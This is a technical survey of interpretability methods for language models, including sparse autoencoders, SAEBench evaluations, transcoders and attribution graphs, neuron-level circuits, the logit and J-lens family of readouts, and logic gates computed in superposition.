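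A dictionary can contain a million features, too many to inspect one by one. Researchers who want a feature for "logic", "reasoning" or "knowledge" therefore often use contrastive selection, keeping the features that are more active on texts with the property than on texts without it. Many sparse probes use the same step to select units. Researchers often then name the features they selected.

Cohen's d is a common way to measure the difference between two groups:

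d = (mean with the property − mean without it) / s

For groups of equal size, s² is the average of the two groups' variances. Dividing by s corrects for scale. In the earlier example, neuron A has a d of 0.4 and neuron B has a d of 5, so B now ranks first.

The correction does not address cue words. The invented "therefore" neuron, which fired in 60 of 100 arguments and 5 of 100 other texts, has a d of 1.45 if it always fires at the same strength. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. Suppose another feature fires on syllogisms whatever their wording. Syllogisms make up 20 of the arguments and none of the other texts, so its d is only 0.71, and contrastive selection ranks it below the "therefore" neuron even though it responds to a kind of inference rather than a word.

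When the dictionary is large, some features will also appear to differ between the groups by chance. With 65,000 features and 100 texts in each group, the largest Cohen's d would be about 0.6 even if no feature truly differed, assuming independent and normally distributed activations. Features selected by contrast are therefore only candidates, and they still need to be tested for specificity and for whether the model uses them.

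### Whether better reconstruction makes features more useful

Most work on SAE design aims to reconstruct activations more accurately with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that this goal is not enough, because a dictionary with one entry for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active feature but explain nothing. They therefore scored more than 200 SAEs, covering seven designs, on eight tests.

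| Test | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well does the model predict text when the reconstruction replaces the activation? |
| Automated interpretability | Can a language model predict from a description where a feature fires? |
| Sparse probing | Can one to five features predict a labelled property? |
| Feature absorption | Does a general feature fail to fire where a more specific one does? |
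| RAVEL | Can an intervention put Paris in Japan but leave its language French? |
| Unlearning | Can suppressing features remove knowledge of biology and little else? |
| Spurious correlation removal | If a classifier for professions relies on gender, does ablating gender features fix it? |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Does ablating the features for one class harm only that class's probe? |

Loss recovered compares the effect of replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction to the effect of setting it to zero. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with the activation at zero, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the SAE recovers 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95%. The remaining 0.4 can still mean a considerable loss of ability, because that is a large difference in loss between language models.

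Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably make features more useful. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to rebuild activations from small parts of the dictionary as well as from the whole, were slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measures but did best on five of the eight tests at typical levels of sparsity. Their advantage in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. On several tests, methods that don't use SAEs beat every SAE.

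Some of these tests have since turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell during training when the test ablated 500 features, as if training made the SAE worse. Both tests were among the five that favoured Matryoshka SAEs, so the evidence for that design now comes mainly from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

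Small differences are hard to interpret on most of the tests. When Chanin scored the same SAE five times, single-feature probing scores had to be 0.035 apart to differ reliably. For the version of this probing test that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, 0.004 was enough. Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka designs on 34 scores. Only seven scores distinguished the designs better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction.

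### Transcoders

SAE features describe what an activation contains at one point in the model. They do not directly show how the next MLP layer turns some features into others, because each feature's effect passes through thousands of neurons whose responses depend on the other features present. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output from a few active features. These features stand in for the neurons, and an earlier feature affects a later one through a fixed weight, which is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction.

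To intervene on a transcoder feature, a researcher changes the feature activations from z to z′ and adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP's real output. This preserves the part of the output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses this method on Qwen-3 models, with transcoders of 163,840 features.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all the layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

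ŷ(layer L) = sum of the contributions of all features that read at layers 1 to L

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the chains of features that a researcher has to follow. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT had Copenhagen features only in layer 1, and these wrote directly to the later layers.

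The simplification may also hide part of the model's mechanism. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT did not. If the model does use this reinforcement, the CLT reproduces the model's outputs by a different mechanism.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG".

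The method starts with a replacement model, in which the reconstructions of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replace all the MLP outputs. On its own, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest CLT, which has 10 million features, gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

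Researchers then build a local replacement model for each prompt. They keep the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run, and at every layer and token position they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. These corrections guarantee that the final output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it.

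The nodes of the graph are the active transcoder features at each token position, the token embeddings, the likely output words and the corrections, which researchers call error nodes. An error node sends influence to later nodes, but the graph does not explain where its content came from. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = activation of s × w(s → t)

where w adds up all the direct routes from the decoder directions of s to the encoder direction of t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. For instance, suppose that a feature on "Digital" has an activation of 4, and a head at the last token gives that word an attention weight of 0.6. After the head's matrix W has transformed the feature's decoder direction, its dot product with the encoder direction of a "say D" feature is 0.5. The edge weight is 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2. If other features contribute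 −0.3 and an error node contributes 0.4, the total input is 1.3. With a threshold of 1 the "say D" feature fires, and without "Digital" it would not.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. Multiplying the edges along a path gives the path's strength, and adding the strengths of all paths from a node to the output gives the node's influence. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. On another acronym prompt, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that explain a probe's score instead of an output word.

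Researchers usually simplify the result further by grouping similar features by hand. For example, Ameisen and colleagues treated three features that fired on "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts as one, because only the D mattered for the acronym. None of the automatic methods they tried produced all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions, in graphs that use neurons instead of transcoder features.

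### Checking a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only through features. The completeness score is less strict. It measures the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes. In the "say D" example, the error node supplies 0.4 of the 1.9 total in absolute value, or 21%. On one prompt, a CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while a graph from separate transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the layers of a CLT share one budget of active features. Over 100 prompts, this raised replacement by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with a fixed budget for each layer.

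Researchers also intervene on the original model to test whether it uses the mechanism, which these scores do not measure. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for "say DA_", as the graph predicts. Predictions are less exact for arithmetic. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changes the answer from 95 to 98, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answers 91.

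Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. The graphs were less accurate about the detailed effects of an intervention. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The tests on individual examples were also lenient, because the researchers usually perturbed whole groups of features, pushed them to the negative of their normal value, and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest.

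Other groups have adopted circuit tracing. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe open-source libraries for tracing circuits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* supports the claim that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can reveal interesting structure, but reports hints that sparse models differ in how they break a mechanism down.

### What a graph leaves out

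On some prompts, error nodes dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they miss cases in which the model's answer depends on one feature suppressing another. A feature may also be less general than its label implies. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'".

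The most serious omission is how the model computes attention patterns. Because these patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model selected that word because it followed "Aunt". Likewise, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, has the same limitation.

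Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention with pairs of features. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the activation at the position that attends (the query side) and the activation at the position it attends to (the key side). If SAE features with activations aᵢ and directions dᵢ make up the query side, and features with activations bⱼ and directions eⱼ make up the key side, then

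score = sum over all pairs of aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢ · W_QK eⱼ) + bias and error terms

where W_QK is a matrix of the head. In the Sally example, features for the name of an aunt or uncle were important on the key side. When the researchers removed them from the scores of a set of relevant heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, moving "correct answer" features to another option changed which letter the model chose.

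The method has drawbacks. With 100 active features on each side, a single head has 10,000 pairs to consider. The pairs explain the attention score but not fully the final attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the competing positions. To identify which heads carry each edge, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs at every layer, so edges through the MLPs were no longer linear and might hold only for the prompt being studied.

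Work in 2026 has tried to include attention while keeping transcoders. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combines transcoders with Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Lorsa replaces a model's attention heads with thousands of simpler ones, each of which writes along a single direction and is usually inactive. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that draws these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas question. For each Lorsa node, the tool lists the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention score.

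Attention scores can also be split without an SAE. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces in which queries and keys align. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks a score into contributions from pairs of weight components.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. The sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original model to account for 90% of the attribution on the edges of ten graphs. The explanation is simpler, but it describes the retrained model and may not hold for the original.

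## Neurons and word directions as features

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders need training before use, and their features never account for the whole activation. Some researchers therefore look for features that need no learned dictionary. One approach goes back to the model's own MLP neurons. Another, the J-lens, computes a direction for every token in the vocabulary. These directions are used to measure how strongly a middle-layer activation disposes the model to say each token.

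### Why researchers set neurons aside

Early interpretability research studied single neurons, mostly in image models, and many matched recognisable concepts. The most famous exception, a neuron in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire recalls two results from 2023 in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). When Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

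Superposition seemed to explain this. If a model represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons only because the concepts don't interfere, the grouping is arbitrary, and studying the neurons one by one will reveal little. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list other reasons for the move to learned features, including earlier evidence that the explanation of a neuron changes with the set of texts used.

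Researchers returned to neurons for several reasons. Dictionaries had shown no consistent advantage in probing, and circuit studies had rarely compared them with a model's neurons. Newer models also use a different kind of MLP, so their neurons differ from those in older models.

### How a SwiGLU neuron works

The simple neuron described earlier has one input vector and a ReLU. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use SwiGLU neurons, which have two input vectors, called the gate and the up projection:

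g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

Here x is the residual stream after normalisation, and a is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds a × w_out to the stream, where w_out is its fixed output vector. The function SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)) is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is well below zero.

| Gate reading g | Up reading u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
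| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

When the gate is closed, as in the last two rows, the neuron adds very little to the stream. When the gate is open, the sign of the up reading determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. One neuron can therefore push the stream in opposite directions on two different sets of texts. Researchers often label the two signs separately, and Cammarata calls them the neuron's poles.

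### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether circuits made of neurons need to be larger than circuits made of SAE features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers", and should give "like" a higher probability than "likes". In the paired sentence, "manager" replaces "managers", so the correct verb is "likes". They used four sentence templates, each with 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it.

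The researchers gave each unit a score for its effect on the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, and kept the k units with the highest scores. They then replaced the activation of every other unit with its average over the dataset and measured the logit difference again:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (whole model − everything averaged)

If the difference is normally 4, is 0 when every unit's activation is replaced with its average, and is 3.6 when only the circuit keeps its real activations, the faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula, but replaces the circuit's activations with their averages and leaves the other units unchanged. It should be near 0, because otherwise units outside the circuit can do the same job.

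Neurons looked worse than SAE features in earlier studies partly because those studies used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons' activations. The output vector is the sum of all the neurons' contributions to the residual stream, where individual entries need not mean anything. When Arora and colleagues used the activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features.

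Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better scoring method, RelP. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two paired inputs and can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one backward pass. It multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient that treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the factor 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) in SiLU as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever two quantities multiply, as in a SwiGLU neuron, to avoid counting the same effect twice. With these scores, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position.

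This is good evidence that the model uses those neurons for agreement, since the researchers tested the circuits on the original model. However, the task is easy for small circuits because the sentences in a template are alike. Replacing a neuron with its average preserves everything the sentences have in common and removes little except whether the noun is singular or plural. The connections were also less sparse than the neurons. In a test that started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

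Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Their method returned 257 neurons, and they hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". An earlier study with cross-layer transcoders had found the same groups in a different model. The agreement is less striking because the researchers knew those groups when they chose the 23 neurons, and because some of the labels are loose. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds mainly to words ending in "un".

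The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to change the top answer from the capital to the state. The researchers acknowledge that 257 neurons are still too many for a person to interpret easily.

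### Goodfire's case for neurons

As a broader working hypothesis, Cammarata argues in his essay that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1. He writes that design problems overloaded the network's last layers, and that weak tools made them look even more incoherent. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer, up from almost none. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car, but they did not combine unrelated concepts.

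For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks most of the remaining cases that look polysemantic are examples of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, for the Titanic, seemed to have unrelated jobs because the measuring tool looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

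Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function and on how weak an activation one includes. This matters for claims of specificity. The history of the "iy" neuron explains its three triggers, but a researcher who labelled it "do it yourself" would be wrong about much of what makes it fire.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

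To test sparsity, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass. This raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from strong activations. To find out how many functions each neuron has, they traced which earlier units made it fire and how later units used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that was far more important than the rest. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as one for Colorado that had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

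They also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each, which they tested in three ways:

- Detection: a language model that read the description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Simulation: the researchers ablated the neuron and substituted activations predicted from the description. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
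- Synthesis: text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection score is the least demanding of these because random text is easy to rule out. As with sparse probes, when a neuron rarely fires, even a small error rate would make most detections false alarms. A vague description has a harder time passing the simulation test, because the predicted activations have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use.

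### Objections, and the case for dictionaries

The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models. The study measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models,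 by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

These numbers are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons, because choosing between "like" and "likes" requires a much smaller part of a model than predicting every possible next word well. But the numbers also imply that a complete account of one token in a large model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a clear label.

The same study questions the figure for Goodfire's model. The model also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into similar groups. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, which it expects may behave differently.

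*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises another objection, that an explanation should be judged by how well it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The value of Goodfire's descriptions would then depend on which prompts and documents it used. The post suggests testing them on gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that fires only on Colorado in ordinary web pages might behave differently on any of these. SAE features have the same problem, since their labels also come from a sample of texts.

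Even if Cammarata is right about superposition, neurons may not be the units to study. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that features could be at right angles to one another, and so not in superposition, without lining up with the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features, and each feature would involve several neurons. Two-word phrases such as "social security" seem to behave somewhat like this, which may be why transcoders detected them better than neurons did.

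A dictionary can also provide features of the residual stream and attention outputs, whereas neurons exist only inside MLP layers. Researchers can choose the dictionary's size and the number of active features, while the number of neurons is fixed. Unlike neurons, however, a dictionary introduces reconstruction error, and its features depend on how the dictionary was trained.

Labelled examples also help when they are available. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons based on descriptions and example texts and used them to detect harmful writing. The neurons generally detected it better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Steering the model with the neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

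### From the logit lens to the J-lens

A neuron's label usually comes from the texts that make it fire. A lens instead translates an activation into words the model might output. The result is usually a probability for each token, as mischief (2026) explains in *The Logit Lens Zoo*.

The simplest version, the logit lens, comes from the blog post *Interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's final step to an activation h from a middle layer:

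logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end, which is roughly true in late layers but less so in early ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced a correction. For each layer, researchers train a map that turns the activation into a prediction as close as possible to the model's final output. As the *Tuned Lens* documentation explains, such a map can undo rotations, shifts and stretches between layers.

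Matching the final output is a drawback for anyone interested in intermediate steps. On the Dallas question, a map trained in this way has every reason to turn an activation for Texas into "Austin". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did find that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures what an activation causes instead. (Gurnee also led the 2023 study of sparse probes.)

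If someone changes one entry of the residual stream slightly at a middle layer, every entry of the final-layer stream changes a little. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. The J-lens uses an average:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average runs over 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on words that the model has yet to write. The result is one matrix for each layer, and the readout is

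J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to make a word more likely from the way the model uses a concept in one prompt. For example, a direction for Texas might raise the score of "Austin" in a question about capitals and "Houston" in a story about oil. These effects should largely average out, while the tendency to make "Texas" more likely remains.

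| Lens | Map from the middle layer to the last | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None; it uses h as it is | Hard to read in early layers |
| Tuned lens | Trained to match the model's final output | Skips intermediate steps |
| J-lens | Average causal effect on the final layer | Noisy in roughly the first third of the layers |

The logit lens and the J-lens agree closely in the last several layers. Gurnee and colleagues consider the logit lens quite useful, though somewhat less reliable.

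### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J is the J-lens vector of one token. Its dot product with h gives that token's score, apart from normalisation. These vectors can serve as features, like the directions in a dictionary, but each has a word attached. They can also describe other units, such as neurons. Shone and Dunlap use them to interpret neurons' output vectors, and report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

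A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so an activation can be written as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and no negative coefficients. The J-space is the set of activations that such sums can produce.

Two dimensions are enough to show what the restriction does. Suppose that the J-lens vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" are

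v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

The activation (3.6, 0.8) is 3v₁ + 1v₂, so it lies in the J-space. The activation (0, 1) is −0.75v₁ + 1.25v₂, which needs a negative coefficient, so it lies outside the J-space. The nearest point in the J-space is 0.8v₂ = (0.48, 0.64), and the remainder, (−0.48, 0.36), is the part these two words can't describe. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the paper mainly studies, the J-space part accounted for at most 10% of the variance of the activations.

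### Swapping coordinates

The J-lens also allows a precise intervention, which exchanges one concept for another. With the two J-lens vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the researcher computes

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here V† is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds how much of each vector h contains, and σ swaps the two numbers in c.

For h = (3.6, 0.8), the coordinates are c = (3, 1), or three parts "soccer" to one part "rugby". The dot products of h with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, which would exaggerate both because the vectors overlap. Swapping gives σ(c) = (1, 3), and the change to the activation is

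V(σ(c) − c) = −2v₁ + 2v₂ = (−2, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (−0.8, 1.6)

The new activation is h′ = (2.8, 2.4), which is 1v₁ + 3v₂. If the stream had a third dimension in which h had the value 5, that value would not change. Only adding v₂ would leave "soccer" in place, and ablating v₁ would also remove part of "rugby".

Gurnee and colleagues tested the swap by asking the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. When it was about to say "Soccer", swapping the vectors for "soccer" and "rugby" made it say "Rugby". In trials across fourteen categories, they swapped in an item that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers, and it reached the top five 88% of the time.

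This is partly true by construction, since J-lens vectors are chosen for their effect on output words. In a more informative test, the researchers took the model's activations when they told it to talk about a concept, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When they repeated the swap with each part, rescaled to the same strength, swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%. The model's ability to name a concept thus depends on a small part of its representation of that concept. The researchers also tested whether unstated intermediate steps in reasoning depend on the J-space part.

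### Limits and later lenses

The basic J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, such as "Texas". Many names and phrases have no vector, and neither do relations, such as one event causing another. For a relation like this, the lens could at most show a related word, such as "because" or "cause", so the problem of telling a relation from its cue words would remain.

A word's absence from the readout is also poor evidence that the model lacks the corresponding information, because the model can use a property whose name doesn't appear there. In one test, the next word in a passage had to be an adjective. The model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words did appear at three positions in the same passage.

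The method may not suit every model either. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a small, older model. Both lenses share a final bias term that correlated with token frequency (r = 0.66), but removing it did not change which lens scored better.

The J-lens's most obvious weakness is in early layers. Either these layers contain no content that words can express, or the J-lens fails to find it. *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* tests the second possibility. The R-lens computes the same average as the J-lens but simplifies the backward pass with rules like those in RelP. It treats the normalisation factors and part of the SiLU function as constants, and splits the gradient evenly between the two inputs of a SwiGLU neuron. Unlike RelP, it does not modify the backward pass through attention.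 The simplifications reduce the errors that build up as the gradient passes back through many layers.

For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens did not show it at any layer at that position. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models, but its advantage grew with model size.

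To test whether the model uses what the earlier readouts show, the researchers ablated the direction for the unstated intermediate fact in 30 two-hop questions. On nearly all models, ablating the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens or logit-lens direction. Two of the smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions when the researchers ablated only the first half of the layers. So at least some of the noise in early layers came from the lens, not the model.

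Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another version, the J++ lens. The original average gives every position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy gradients. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens rules and filters out spurious tokens. In preliminary tests, researchers found intermediate steps more reliably with it than with either earlier lens. It is still a single linear map at each layer, so researchers can use it for the same readouts and swaps.

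## Logical operations

A logical operation takes statements that are true or false and produces a true or false value. For example, "It is raining and it is cold" is true only if both parts are true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ordinary neurons can compute these operations, so researchers can work out in advance what a feature for each operation should do.

### Logic gates made of neurons

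One ReLU neuron is enough for AND. If features a and b are each 0 or 1, then

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

a OR b = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)

a XOR b = a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

a implies b = 1 − a + ReLU(a + b − 1)

The exclusive or (XOR) of two statements a and b is true when exactly one of them is true. In logic, "a implies b" is false only when a is true and b is false.

| a | b | a + b − 1 | AND | OR | XOR | a implies b |
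|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

NOT a is 1 − a, so it doesn't require a neuron. All sixteen logical operations on two inputs, a and b, are weighted sums of 1, a, b and a AND b. Once a layer has computed the AND, later layers and linear probes can obtain the other operations by adding and subtracting.

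These gates need accurate inputs. In the earlier example of three overlapping arrows, features 1 and 2 each had a reading of 0.5 when both were present. An AND neuron would receive 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 and wrongly output 0. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) therefore require every reading to be within a small error ε of the true value on every input. This is stricter than requiring that a linear probe can tell when each feature is present. They prove that two features can both meet the weaker requirement even though no MLP layer could make their AND readable by a linear probe.

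### Many gates in few neurons

Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons if each AND had its own neuron. Hänni and colleagues show that the ANDs can share neurons if few features are present at once. In their construction, each neuron receives a random selection of the features, all with weight 1, and subtracts 1 from the total. It fires when at least two of its features are present. The average output of all the neurons that receive both features a and b approximates a AND b.

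Suppose ten neurons receive both a and b, and one of them also receives c. If only a and b are present, all ten output 1 and the average is 1. If a and c are present without b, one neuron outputs 1 and the average is 0.1 instead of 0. If all three are present, that neuron outputs 2 and the average is 1.1 instead of 1. These errors shrink as the network grows, because a third feature reaches a smaller share of the neurons in each group.

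For a fixed error and a fixed number of features present, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m, where m is the number of features. This bound matters only for very large networks, because it contains log⁸ m, which for 1,000 features is about 5 million, or ten times the number of pairs. If the features are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of m. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved the first lower bounds on the number of neurons needed to compute in superposition. They found an exponential gap between this number and the number needed to store the features, which can be as low as about log m.

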